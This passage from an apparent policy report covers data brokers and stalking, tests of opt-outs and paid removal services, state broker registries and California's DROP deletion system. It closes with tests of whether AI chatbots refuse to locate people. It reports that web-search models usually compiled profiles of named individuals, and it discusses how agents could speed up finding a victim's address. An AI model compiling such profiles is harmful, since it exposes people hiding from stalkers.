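General stalking figures do not show how often stalkers use data brokers or investigators to find their victims. In the Docusearch ruling, the New Hampshire Supreme Court cited an estimate that about one million women and 371,000 men were stalked each year in the United States. The estimate comes from a 1998 report on the National Violence Against Women Survey and includes victims regardless of how the stalker found them. The court also relied on a law review note about two California stalkers who had obtained home addresses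 through investigators. This evidence is enough to show that the danger was foreseeable, which was the legal question, but not how often stalkers used investigators.

The court's evidence on fraud has the same limitation. The court cited estimates of more than 100,000 victims of identity theft a year and losses of more than $2 billion, but these totals cover identity theft by any means. They do not separate cases in which a thief bought a Social Security number from a broker from those in which the thief stole a wallet or copied a form at work.

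### What an AI agent could have changed

The murders of Boyer and Anderl happened before today's AI agents existed. Boelter admitted using sites that let anyone search for a name without an agent. These cases show that people can do serious harm with personal data and no AI, but they suggest where an agent might make a difference.

In Boyer's case, an AI agent might have found her workplace without the phone call. Many employers now put staff pages online, and many people list their jobs on professional networks. An agent that found such a page would have saved Youens five weeks and the $109 he paid for this information. It would also have bypassed Docusearch's staff and subcontractor, who did not stop him but had several chances to ask why he wanted the information.

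Boelter had more names to look up. If each of 45 searches took ten minutes, he would have needed seven and a half hours, a small part of months of planning. An agent could have saved most of that time without making the attacks much easier. An agent might also have helped the gunman who attacked Salas's family combine details about her home, church and relatives, but he had already assembled a dossier himself.

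All three men were unusually persistent. Severe cases like theirs are the most likely to leave detailed records, while someone who gives up after an evening's search usually leaves none. These cases therefore cannot show whether easier searches would tempt less patient people.

Investigators may not look for the evidence needed to prove that an agent contributed to an attack. A broker's records could show that someone bought an address, and an AI company's logs could show that an agent searched for it, but police would still have to connect both to the offender. Once they have a confession or a weapon, they may have little reason to do so. If the offender ran an open-weight model on a home computer, no AI company would have a log. A case file that doesn't mention an AI agent is therefore weak evidence that the offender did not use one.

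## Tests of opt-outs and paid removal services

Sending opt-outs to hundreds of brokers by hand takes days, so some people pay a removal service to file the opt-outs and repeat them. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly by counting how many listings disappear.

### From request to removal

Under California law, a broker that receives an opt-out request may keep the person's data but must stop selling and sharing it within 15 business days. If the person requests deletion instead, the broker must erase the data and report the result within 45 days. The broker must verify the identity of anyone who requests deletion, which makes it harder for a stranger to have someone else's records erased. It may not require this for an opt-out, but it can ask for enough information to find the record.

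People-search sites usually have their own removal forms. A person finds their profile, copies its web address into the form and confirms the request by email or phone. In *What to Expect When You're Accessing*, Take, Young and colleagues (2024) studied 20 such sites using their own names. They sent requests to ten of the sites, and nine verified the request in some way.

Verification can fail because the broker's record is wrong. One site would confirm requests only through the contact details in its files. Those details were wrong for every researcher it listed, so the researchers had to email customer support. Another site apparently rejected a request because the researcher gave a current address, then accepted it with an old one.

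*It Feels Like Whack-a-mole* (Take, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 people about their experiences of getting their data removed. Four said that a few sites had asked for an identity document, and three had to open an account or buy a subscription before they could claim their profile. These requirements are particularly hard on someone hiding from a former partner, who may have to give a broker a new phone number to get an old one taken down.

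The largest recent test, *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2026), sent 358 opt-out and 322 deletion requests to brokers on California's registry in the names of two invented people. This took about 45 hours, even though the researchers doing it were computer science students in their twenties. For opt-outs, 22% of the brokers demanded proof of identity, which the rules forbid, and another 39% asked for more information than they seemed to need. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people.

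About 70% of the brokers never answered the deletion request. Some may have considered the confirmation page after the online form a sufficient answer, so the share that ignored the request may be lower. Because the people were invented, the test could not show whether brokers would have removed a real record. But about eight brokers said they had deleted data on someone who never existed, so a broker's confirmation is weak evidence that it deleted anything.

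### Why records return

An opt-out removes a listing but not the source record. If a broker copied an address from a property deed or the voter roll, it may copy the address again the next time it collects those records. Two people in the 2022 interviews tried to take their names off the voter roll and found they would have to give up their right to vote. Brokers also buy from one another, so a record that one company sold before the opt-out can come back through another.

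To keep a deleted record from returning, a broker has to keep some information about the person. Six of the sites in the 2024 study mentioned the possibility of records reappearing, but only one said explicitly that it kept people's details to block new listings. In van Kempen and colleagues' study, 66 brokers said they had no data on the invented person who was opting out, and only 11 of these said they had added her to an opt-out list. The others might well list a real person who had opted out as soon as they obtained a record.

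A listing that seems to have returned is sometimes a duplicate that was there all along, perhaps under a former name or an old address. A site may also merge several people into one profile. Two of the researchers in the 2024 study could not get such a profile removed, because the site would delete only pages about a single person.

Other duplicate listings are easier to remove. The same study found that 14 of the 20 sites belonged to four groups of connected sites, and that requests to one site in each group removed the researchers' listings from all 14. Few people would know which four sites to choose, because most of the sites do not explain which other sites a removal covers.

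A relative's listing can still expose someone who has opted out. If a woman removes her own profile but her husband does not remove his, his profile may still show their shared address and name her as a relative. A journalist in the 2022 interviews described using people-search sites similarly for work, finding a person's mother and asking her to pass on a message. Someone in hiding may therefore have to persuade a whole family to opt out.

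It is unclear how often removed records return. Three of the interviewees had seen it happen, while four others who monitored the sites had not. In the 2024 study, no listings returned within two months, but that may be too short a time to tell. One interviewee, who had been removing records for almost 20 years, said they could reappear on the same site after six months or a year.

### Consumer Reports' test of removal services

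Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* (2024) compared seven paid removal services with manual opt-outs. The nonprofit recruited 32 volunteers in New York and California, half of them homeowners and half renters. It signed up four people for each service and filed opt-outs by hand for the remaining four. It checked 13 popular people-search sites after one week, one month and four months, finishing in September 2023.

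| Method | Price per year | Profiles gone after one week | After one month | After four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs by hand | $0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 52% | 58% | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 59% | 61% | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 16% | 26% | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 0% | 2% | 4% |

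Together, the paid services removed 117 of 332 profiles, or 35%. Opting out by hand removed 33 of 47, or 70%. The cheapest service did almost as well as the most expensive.

Each method was tested on only four people, so the small gap between manual opt-outs and the two best services means little, but the gap between the two best and two worst services is too large to dismiss. Consumer Reports' team did the manual opt-outs, and an ordinary person might make more mistakes or give up. The services may also have been at a disadvantage, because the team gave them only basic details and did not answer their follow-up questions. Optery has called the study poorly designed and misleading, even though its service did better than the others.

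The volunteers were relatively easy cases because Consumer Reports excluded people with very common surnames and anyone who had moved in the previous two years. Many people hiding from a stalker have moved recently, so the test is weak evidence of how well the services would work for them.

The team also did not recheck profiles after they disappeared, so the 35% is the share that disappeared at some point, and some of those profiles may have returned by the fourth month. In a Privacy Guides forum discussion of the report, a team member attributed the lack of rechecks to limited time and money, but said that profiles mostly stayed deleted over such a period.

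California law required brokers to respond to opt-outs, while New York had no comparable law. The Californians had 36% of their profiles removed (66 of 184) and the New Yorkers 43% (84 of 195), counting manual opt-outs. The groups are too small to show that the law reduced removals, but the results show no sign that it helped. One reason may be that California's privacy law does not cover publicly available information, such as government records, which people-search sites rely on heavily.

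### A larger test in 2025

*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 71 people each used one of four services for 30 days. On average, the services reported clearing 48.2% of the records they found for each person. Incogni had the highest average, at 76.6%, and Kanary the lowest, at 23.4%.

This does not show that services have improved since the Consumer Reports test. He et al. took the results from the services' own dashboards, and counted a record as cleared if the service had either removed it or not found it. Optery's dashboard did not distinguish between the two. One of the researchers subscribed to all four services and confirmed that the reported removals were real, but this checked only one person's records. Kanary's result is close to the 26% that Consumer Reports found after a month.

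When 25 participants checked the records their removal service had found, they recognised themselves in 41% and said 31% were about someone else. They could not tell whose the remaining 28% were. Removing a namesake's record doesn't help the customer, even though it improves the results shown on the dashboard.

A service could match records more accurately if it knew more about the customer, but then it would hold more information that hackers could steal. All ten services whose requirements the researchers compared asked for at least a name, an email address and a city, and those covering more brokers tended to ask for more. A breach could expose a list of people who are trying not to be found, along with their current details.

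Using several services would increase this risk, but one service may not cover enough brokers. The ten services together covered 1,759 brokers, and only ten brokers appeared on every service's list.

### Opt-out pages hidden from search engines

People who opt out by hand first have to find the right page. For *We caught companies making it harder to delete your personal data online* (2025), The Markup and CalMatters checked the websites of all 499 brokers then registered in California and found that 35 had put code on their opt-out or deletion pages to stop search engines from listing them. One of these companies, Telesign, also had no link to its form on its homepage, so people had to find the link in a privacy policy of about 7,000 words.

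Most of the companies that replied said they had not known about the code. Two said they had added it to avoid spam. The code probably did little to stop removal services, which could find the pages through the state's registry. It was more of an obstacle for people who had never heard of the registry and searched for a company's name and "opt out", though nobody measured how many of them gave up.

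Publicity led many of the companies to stop hiding their opt-out pages. Twelve soon removed the code, and Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to five large brokers about the practice. In February 2026 the Joint Economic Committee Minority reported that four of the five had made their opt-outs easier to find, while the fifth, Findem, had not responded. Findem changed its practice by May, according to the Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026). The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) found that only eight of the original 35 companies were still hiding their pages that month. One of the eight, Fideo, defended the practice by saying it wanted people to start from its homepage, where they would find instructions.

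### Removal companies with ties to people-search sites

A removal service has customers only as long as brokers keep listing people, so its interests differ somewhat from its customers' interests. If records never came back, few customers would need to renew.

Onerep is the best-known case of a closer connection between a removal service and data brokers. He and colleagues cite a March 2024 report by the news site KrebsOnSecurity that the company's chief executive had founded dozens of people-search firms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used Onerep for its removal service, Mozilla Monitor. The Verge reported that month that Mozilla was ending the partnership, but He and colleagues still described Mozilla and Onerep as partners and found that the two services' lists of brokers were nearly identical. Onerep was still in business in July 2026, when TechRadar published Ionescu's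 *OneRep Review* (2026).

The executive's ties mean that Onerep's customers may be giving their current address to someone who has made money from publishing addresses. The ties do not prove that Onerep misused its customers' details or helped their records return. The team member who joined the forum discussion said that none of the services Consumer Reports tested had such ties.

Advertising also connects people-search sites with paid removal services. After removing a volunteer's profile from one people-search site, Consumer Reports saw an advertisement there for Onerep. Take and colleagues found three sites that, after people opted out, referred them to paid removal services. Such sites may earn money from people's wish to be removed as well as from selling their profiles.

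Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Kiplinger's *I Tried Incogni to Remove My Personal Information Online. Here's What Happened* (2026) includes a notice that the publisher may earn a commission when readers buy through its links. The review may be honest, but one writer's experience would be weak evidence even without a commission. Consumer Reports disclosed that it has its own app for sending requests to companies, and it left the app out of its test.

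### How much partial removal helps

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 people-search sites list a woman and a removal service clears 70% of the listings, about the best result in Consumer Reports' test, leaving six. Suppose also that each listing has a 50% chance of showing her current address, independently of the others.

An agent that checks all 20 sites needs only one correct address. The chance that at least one of the six remaining listings shows it is 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 98%. A person who checks only three sites is much less likely to find it, because each site now has a 30% chance of listing the woman they are looking for and a 15% chance of showing the right address.

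| Searcher | Chance of finding her address before removal | Chance after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A person who checks three sites | 88% | 39% |
| An agent that checks all 20 | Almost 100% | 98% |

So the same removals more than halve the danger from a careless searcher but barely reduce the danger from a thorough one. A patient person could check all 20 sites, but with an agent this takes little effort. The agent might also find the address somewhere that opt-outs don't reach, such as an old news story.

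The calculation is probably too pessimistic for someone who has just moved. If only one of the 20 sites has her new address, the service has a 70% chance of clearing that listing, so the agent's chance of finding the address on these sites falls from near certainty to 30%. Brokers also copy one another, so the six remaining listings could easily all show the same outdated address.

There is some evidence that partial removal deters harassers. One person interviewed by Take and colleagues believed that removing their data in advance had cut short a doxxing campaign against them because the harassers found less and lost interest, though the interviewee could not be certain. Researchers testing removal services counted listings but did not have anyone try to find the volunteers before and after removal.

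### Who should bear the burden

Sharma, Kadri and Adler argue in *Brokering Safety* that the law should require brokers, rather than victims, to do most of the work of getting personal information removed. A response in the California Law Review, *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*, sets out their reasoning. Abuse harms victims, and opting out harms them again because they have to search for themselves on one site after another, give more personal information to the companies that exposed them, and keep checking for years. The law offers little help, because it mostly applies after the harm has happened and may require proof that a broker intended it.

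Sharma, Kadri and Adler propose a federal system in which a victim would make one request to the government, supported by a sworn statement instead of a police report or court order. Brokers would have to check the system regularly, remove the person's information and keep it from returning. Brokers that failed to do so could face penalties, with narrow protection for honest mistakes. California already lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker, but Sharma, Kadri and Adler want to close the loophole for publicly available information.

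The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment, which generally protects the publication of truthful information. Sharma, Kadri and Adler reply that brokers sell facts without expressing anything through them, so courts should protect brokers less than other speakers. It is uncertain whether courts would agree.

The argument for letting individuals choose is that people want different things. Some are happy for an old friend to find them, and Consumer Reports acknowledges that some people are not troubled by these profiles. Journalists also use people-search sites to trace sources. A rule that removed everyone by default would override those preferences and restrict more truthful information than a rule that removed people only on request. Hassan, who pressed the brokers about their hidden pages, also speaks of giving Americans a choice.

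But this argument supports letting people decide, not making them fill in hundreds of forms. Under the proposal in *Brokering Safety*, a victim would still choose whether to be listed, but would have to choose only once. Brokers are also better placed to carry out that choice, because they know which records they hold, including duplicates, and can block a record when they buy it again. The person it describes may not notice for months that it has returned.

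The response in the California Law Review objects that even this system leaves victims to take the first step, usually after someone has abused them. It argues instead for limits on what data companies may collect and how they may use it, which would leave brokers with less to sell about everyone. Such limits could protect people who do not yet know they are in danger. Congress came close to passing them in 2022 and 2024, but both bills failed, partly because of disputes over whether they should override state laws and let individuals sue.

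## Studies of state broker registries and deletion laws

A broker registry is a public list that a state requires data brokers to join. It gives residents the names of companies they may never have heard of, and gives regulators and researchers a list of companies to check. But a registered broker can keep selling the same records to the same customers. What a stranger can get changes only if brokers have further duties, such as deleting records on request or vetting buyers.

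### The older registries compared

According to *Independence Day surprise* (Stauss and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), New Jersey became the seventh state with a data broker law in June 2026. *Connecticut's New Data Broker Law SB 4* (Fox Rothschild, 2026) lists the other six as California, Connecticut, Nevada, Oregon, Texas and Vermont. Nevada lets residents opt out of sales but has no registry.

The table compares the four oldest registries. The Vermont column gives the terms of a 2026 law whose main provisions take effect in January 2027. The Texas and Oregon columns give the terms of laws passed in 2023.

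| | Vermont | California | Texas | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Businesses that sell or license data on residents with whom they have no direct relationship | Businesses that sell data on residents with whom they have no direct relationship | Brokers that get over half their revenue from data they did not collect directly, or any revenue from such data on more than 50,000 people | Businesses that sell or license data on residents with whom they have no direct relationship |
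| Main disclosures | Sensitive data, breaches, how the broker vets buyers, and sharing with governments or AI developers | Sensitive data, numbers of privacy requests, and sharing with governments or AI developers | Categories of data, breaches and children's data | Whether and how people can opt out |
| Annual fee | $900 | $6,000 | $300 | $600 |
| Penalty for not registering | $200 a day | $200 a day | $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year | Up to $500 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
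| Deletion under the broker law | On request to each broker | On one request to all brokers | None | None |

The penalty caps in Texas and Oregon make it cheap for brokers to stay unregistered. Vermont used to have the same problem. Its old penalty was $50 a day with a cap of $10,000, so the fine stopped growing after 200 days, according to LexBlog's *Vermont Amends Its Data Broker Law* (2026). Under the new rules, a broker that stays unregistered for a full year owes $73,000.

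Vermont has also added a duty to vet buyers that no other state has. Davis+Gilbert's *Vermont and New Jersey Data Broker Laws* (2026) explains that brokers must make a reasonable effort to verify a buyer's identity, review the stated purpose, and refuse the sale if they have reasonable grounds to expect misuse. Such a rule would have required most of the brokers that sold military records to the Duke University team to ask harder questions. It might also have mattered in Amy Boyer's case, where nobody checked the buyer's purpose. But the Vermont law excludes publicly available information, so a people-search site could argue that it need not vet someone who wants an address from a property record.

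Vermont's legislature rejected a proposal to let residents ask all data brokers to delete their data through a single request. It ordered a study of the idea instead, with a final report due in December 2028. Meanwhile, residents will have to write to each broker separately, and each will have 30 days to comply, according to Mondaq's *Vermont Just Changed the Rules for Data Brokers*.

### Connecticut and New Jersey

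Connecticut's governor signed a data broker law in May 2026. The law bans the sale of precise location data and makes Connecticut the second state to plan a central deletion platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Law Bans Location Data Sales, Targets Data Brokers* (2026). Registration starts in January 2027, but brokers do not have to publish figures on the requests they receive until July 2029 or undergo an independent audit until July 2031. Fox Rothschild puts the fine at up to $200 a day for each consumer affected, which could quickly exceed a flat daily fine.

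New Jersey bans the sale of sensitive data, which includes health information, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, immigration status and precise location. The ban applies even if the person consents, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law*. The penalty is $50,000 per record. Someone who sold a list of 5,000 New Jersey residents and their religions at 25 cents a record, the price in one of the Duke purchases, would receive $1,250 and could face a penalty of $250 million.

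New Jersey requires both brokers and "data collectors" to register. Data collectors are businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers, such as a shop that sells its purchase records. Annual fees range from $5,000 to $1.5 million, depending on how many people's data the company sells. The registry will not open until spring 2027, and Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators will consider complaints that the law is unclear when they enforce the ban on sensitive data.

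EPIC's *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026) lists Maryland, Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut as states that already ban the sale of some or all sensitive data. Such bans could make it much harder to buy a list of clinic visitors. But New Jersey's list of sensitive data does not include home addresses, so its ban does not affect most of a people-search site's business.

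### Brokers missing from the registries

A registry is also incomplete if brokers fail to register. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an analysis of four state registries which found that hundreds of brokers registered in one state were missing from others. Some may not have had to register everywhere, because states define brokers differently and a company might hold no data on Vermont residents, for example. But large brokers usually cover the whole country, so these reasons are unlikely to explain all the missing registrations.

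That comparison cannot detect a broker that has registered nowhere. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) looks for such companies itself. Its *Board decisions* page lists nine companies that it penalised under the Delete Act between November 2025 and August 2026. One of them, SalesIntel Research, is based in Virginia. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, which equals 182 days at $200 a day.

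Such fines may be leading more brokers to register. The California registry had 522 brokers when Gueorguieva and colleagues studied it in 2025 and more than 650 by October 2026. The increase might also include new companies, or existing ones that registered because of the agency's explanations of the law.

Registered brokers can be hard to recognise. CalPrivacy warned in December 2025 that some used trade names or websites missing from their registrations. Gueorguieva and colleagues found apparently unrelated companies with nearly identical privacy policies and, in some cases, the same request figures or contact details. Someone who opts out of one such company may not realise that another holds the same record.

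Brokers' registry entries may also be wrong. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement staff have seen incorrect entries, and warns that each can carry a penalty of $200 for every day it stays online, even if the mistake was honest. Counts based on the registry, including the number of brokers that sell to AI developers, therefore depend on the accuracy of the brokers' answers.

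### The Stanford study of California brokers

Gueorguieva and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested how well registered brokers followed California's privacy law before the state's central deletion system began. The law requires brokers to publish how many privacy requests of each kind they received in the previous year, how many they granted and refused, and how long they took to respond. The researchers read the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025, and again at least 45 days after the July 1 deadline.

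After the deadline, only 9.2% of brokers published everything required, and 45% published no request figures. The 9.2% figure is low partly because a broker failed if it left out any one type of request. But even deletions and opt-outs, the types reported most often, appeared on only 53% of brokers' sites. Compliance improved after the deadline, so some brokers may have been late rather than unwilling.

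The figures brokers published on their websites were often unreliable. California's 2026 registry should have contained the same figures for 2024, but of the 457 brokers the researchers could match, only 27 (5.9%) had given identical numbers in both places. The law fines brokers for failing to register or delete records on time, but not for leaving the figures off their websites, which probably explains much of the problem.

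The researchers examined the forms of 250 brokers to see how hard the brokers made it to send a request. They randomly chose 50 brokers that had published no figures, then ranked the rest by number of requests and randomly chose 50 from each quarter. They weighted the results to represent all 522 brokers.

| Problem | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| No way to exercise all six privacy rights | 43% |
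| Separate forms that ask for the same information | 43% |
| Identity check where the law forbids one | 37% |
| Too much text to search or scroll through | 30% |
| CAPTCHA puzzle | 21% |
| Request for sensitive or hard-to-find information, such as a device number | 20% |
| Broken links or contact details | 10% |

Overall, 72% of brokers broke the law in at least one way. One made people who wanted to opt out solve eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row, including arithmetic and rotated objects.

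About 88% of brokers offered a way to request deletion and 84% a way to stop sales, so the problem shown in the table's first row is less serious for someone who only wants a record deleted. The rights that brokers left out were often less familiar, such as the right to limit the use of sensitive data. Brokers that published their results reported granting over 80% of most types of request. These figures are self-reported, and brokers that granted fewer requests had more reason not to publish.

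Few people sent requests. The median broker that published figures received 3,268 requests of all kinds in 2024, though one received more than 29 million. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that nearly 150 of about 570 brokers reported no deletion requests from Californians. An obscure marketing broker may hold as much about a person as a famous people-search site, but few people would think to send it a request.

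Gueorguieva and colleagues recommend standard forms, a single repository for brokers' figures, fines for brokers that fail to publish them, and a right for individuals to sue. Californians generally cannot sue and have to complain to CalPrivacy instead. The legislature gave up a broad right to sue in 2018, in a compromise with the technology industry that kept a stronger proposal off the ballot. Allowing lawsuits would make enforcement less dependent on one agency with limited staff, but it would also expose companies to claims over minor mistakes.

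### How DROP handles a request

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) avoids most of these obstacles by sending one deletion request to all registered brokers. It opened to residents in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. A request takes less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). The students who sent 680 requests to California brokers by hand needed about 45 hours.

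A resident first uses another state agency's identity system to prove that they live in California. DROP records only whether they passed. They then enter details that brokers can use to find their records, such as a name, email address and phone number. They can also add the numbers that identify their phone, television or car.

DROP immediately hashes these details, turning each one into a string of characters that is meant to be impractical to reverse. The same input always gives the same string. A broker downloads the hashed requests, puts its own records into the standard format, hashes them in the same way and looks for matches. If the broker has the resident's phone number, the strings will match and it will know which record to delete, but if it has only an old number, they will not match.

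Hashing hides phone numbers less well than it hides long passwords, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. A broker that knows the hashing method could in principle hash them all and compare the results with the hashed numbers in deletion requests. It would learn which numbers belong to people who want their data deleted, but not those people's addresses.

A broker must check DROP at least every 45 days, and results can take up to 90 days to appear. The resident then sees one of five results for each broker:

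- *Deleted* means that the broker found the person and erased everything the law does not allow it to keep.
- *Exempted* means that it found the person but may keep the record.
- *Opted out* means that the details matched several people, as a shared family phone might. The broker may keep the data but must stop selling it.
- *Not found* means that the broker has no record, or has one that did not match.
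- *Pending* means that the broker has not reported a result.

One request also covers data the broker collects or buys later. The broker must keep enough information to recognise the person and delete any new copy of the record, which addresses the main weakness of ordinary opt-outs.

The fine for missing a deletion is $200 a day for each request. A broker that ignored 1,000 matching requests for 30 days could owe $6 million, far more than it would owe for failing to register.

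### Results from the first months of DROP

DROP sign-ups grew from about 300,000 in June 2026 to more than 550,000 at the start of October. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that by then at least one broker had deleted data on 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70% of them. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by late November DROP had more than 600,000 users, averaging over 200 deletions each.

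That implies more than 120 million deletions, which no manual opt-out campaign could match. It also implies that roughly two-thirds of brokers had not reported deleting a typical user's data. Many of them probably never had any, since brokers that sell business contacts or schoolteachers' email addresses do not cover everyone. Others may hold exempt records, or old details that failed to match.

The figures come from brokers' own reports to DROP. Brokers have sometimes confirmed deleting data on invented people, so some of the 120 million deletions may not be real. Independent audits begin in 2028, and brokers must hand over the results only if CalPrivacy asks. The agency issued every order on its enforcement list before the first 45-day processing period ended in mid-September, so those orders don't show whether the system works either.

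The more than 600,000 users are also only about 1.5% of California's population. People who sign up are probably more worried about privacy than most, and some will already have opted out of the best-known sites. People who don't know that someone is looking for them have little reason to join. Only California residents can join.

### Records that DROP leaves in place

The largest gap is the exemption for publicly available information. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* notes that brokers do not have to delete information that the government makes public. Other laws create further exemptions, including for credit reports and some medical and financial records.

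Suppose a Californian called Ruth Pell, who is invented, owns her house and submits a DROP request. Brokers and other companies hold these records about her:

| Record | Source | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Property deed | Stays, as a public record |
| Home address | Magazine subscription | Goes |
| Mobile number | Online shop | Goes |
| Phone movements | App | Go, if the broker can match the phone to her |
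| Predicted income and interest in gambling | Broker's own inference | Go |
| Divorce case | Court file | Stays, as a public record |
| Credit report | Lenders | Stays, under federal credit law |
| Purchases at a shop she uses | The shop's own till | Stay, because the shop is not a data broker |

A people-search site that copied Ruth's address from the deed may keep showing it, but one that bought it from the magazine must delete it. A site that got it from both could delete the magazine's copy, keep the deed's, and show visitors the same address as before. DROP would still correctly report her record as "deleted", because that status means only that the broker has erased what it had to.

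DROP may therefore protect tenants better than homeowners. If Ruth rented her home, no deed would name her, though a court file still could, and brokers would be more likely to have learned her address from a company. A people-search site might also remove her whole profile to avoid sorting public facts from private ones, as many already do for people who opt out. CalPrivacy's figures do not show how often this happens, because they combine people-search sites with other brokers.

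The exemption matters less for fraud and advertising than for stalking. DROP can remove data on purchases, movements and predicted weaknesses, which someone might want when choosing whom to defraud, but it may not remove a person's address, which is mainly what a stalker needs.

California's general privacy law lets people ask any large business to delete their data, but only data that the business collected from them. A shop can refuse to delete an income estimate that it bought from a broker. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that a newer law will extend the right to bought data from January 2027. Ruth could then have the shop's estimate erased, though she would have to ask the shop separately.

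In *Connecticut passes law to establish data broker registry and one-stop deletion mechanism*, Bateman (2026) says that the state's law broadens deletion rights over publicly available information. If those rights cover addresses from deeds, Connecticut's deletion platform could do more for someone in hiding than California's DROP.

### Daniel's Law and the First Amendment

Some laws protect certain people's addresses even when the addresses are public. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after the attack on Judge Salas's family. Judges, prosecutors, police officers and certain others can tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number, and the company has ten business days to comply. A court can award at least $1,000 for each violation. Congress passed a narrower law for federal judges in 2022.

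Daniel's Law differs from DROP in three ways that matter for safety. It covers an address copied from a deed, it applies to companies that are not data brokers, and it lets people sue. They can also transfer their claims, as more than 19,000 people did to the company Atlas. A website that wrongly disclosed one address for each of them would owe at least $19 million. Such sums give companies a strong reason to comply, but could ruin a small company that mishandled a batch of emails.

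Data brokers argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly protected people who publish truthful, lawfully obtained information, particularly from public records, and in 2011 it treated the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions as speech. Daniel's Law restricts speech based on its subject, so the state must usually show a compelling reason and choose narrow means. The brokers also object that the law protects an address whether or not anyone has threatened its owner, and that a determined person might still find the address on the deed.

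The law's defenders reply that protecting judges and police officers from murder is as compelling a reason as a state can have. They also argue that an exact address usually adds little to public debate, and they point out that the law applies only after the person has asked for the address not to be disclosed. They answer the point about deeds by appealing to practical obscurity, the idea that a record can be public but still hard to find.

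A New Jersey journalist presented a harder case, because he was not selling addresses. He had learned through a public records request that a city's police director lived far from the city, and he wanted to publish the exact address as evidence. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that the story was a matter of public concern but ruled against him. He could still make his point by reporting which town the official lived in. But a reporter investigating whether a judge had received a favourable property deal, for example, might need to identify the house.

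The brokers asked a federal trial judge to strike down the law as a whole. The judge refused in 2024, and the brokers appealed. The appeals court then asked the New Jersey Supreme Court whether the law punishes companies that were not at fault, because a penalty for innocent mistakes is harder to reconcile with free speech. The state court's 2026 opinion addressed that question but not the First Amendment.

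If courts uphold deletion laws that protect officials, legislators could more confidently offer the same protection to stalking victims. One argument for Daniel's Law, that threats against judges endanger the courts, would not apply to these victims. But a victim of domestic violence may face a more specific danger than most judges do, and her address is even less likely to matter to public debate.

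### Federal proposals and European law

The United States has no general privacy law giving everyone the rights Californians have. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to treat many data brokers as credit reporting agencies. Companies could then have sold names, addresses and Social Security numbers from credit files only for purposes that credit law allows, such as a loan application. The rule would have closed off the kind of source that gave Docusearch Amy Boyer's Social Security number, but it would not have restricted information from property deeds. Businesses objected that they use credit file data to detect fraud. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying it was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

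House Republicans proposed a national privacy law in April 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the draft would override state privacy laws and not let individuals sue. At a House hearing, its backers called it a commonsense extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

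The effect of a national privacy law would depend on where someone lives. More than half the states have no general privacy law, so even a weak national one could give their residents new rights. Californians could lose a system that has already produced millions of deletions, depending on how courts interpret the national law's override of state laws. CalPrivacy has lobbied against the override. Congress could avoid this trade-off by setting a minimum that states may exceed, but that would be less useful to businesses that want one set of rules.

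Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and has no general exemption for data that is already public. A European people-search site would therefore have to justify listing someone's address even if it came from a government record. These rules are much stronger on paper than DROP, but Gueorguieva and colleagues report that European authorities investigate brokers case by case and struggle to find out what they do, because the GDPR does not single out brokers or make them register. Some academics have suggested that Europe should copy California's registry.

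## Tests of whether AI models refuse to profile or locate people

Even the newest broker laws leave many home addresses in public files and on people-search sites, but AI companies can build their products to refuse to look them up. In tests from 2025 and early 2026, most leading chatbots refused a direct request for a home address, but models with web search usually agreed to compile a profile of a named person.

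### Why a single request is hard to judge

Someone might give a chatbot a woman's name and the city she used to live in, and ask where she lives now. The user might be a process server delivering court papers, a journalist who wants her side of a story, an old friend, or the woman herself, checking what strangers can find. It might also be the former partner she moved away from. They all need the same search and would probably ask for it in similar words.

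Asking why the user wants someone's address helps only a little, because a stalker can claim to be an old friend and a chatbot usually cannot check. The rest of the conversation may reveal more, for example if the user complains that the person has stopped answering messages. But many dangerous users will not mention anything like that.

Most people who look someone up probably mean no harm, so even a model with good judgement would wrongly refuse many of them. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests for an address come from dangerous people. A model that recognised 90% of them, and wrongly suspected 10% of everyone else, would refuse 90 dangerous requests and 990 innocent ones, or 11 innocent requests for each dangerous one.

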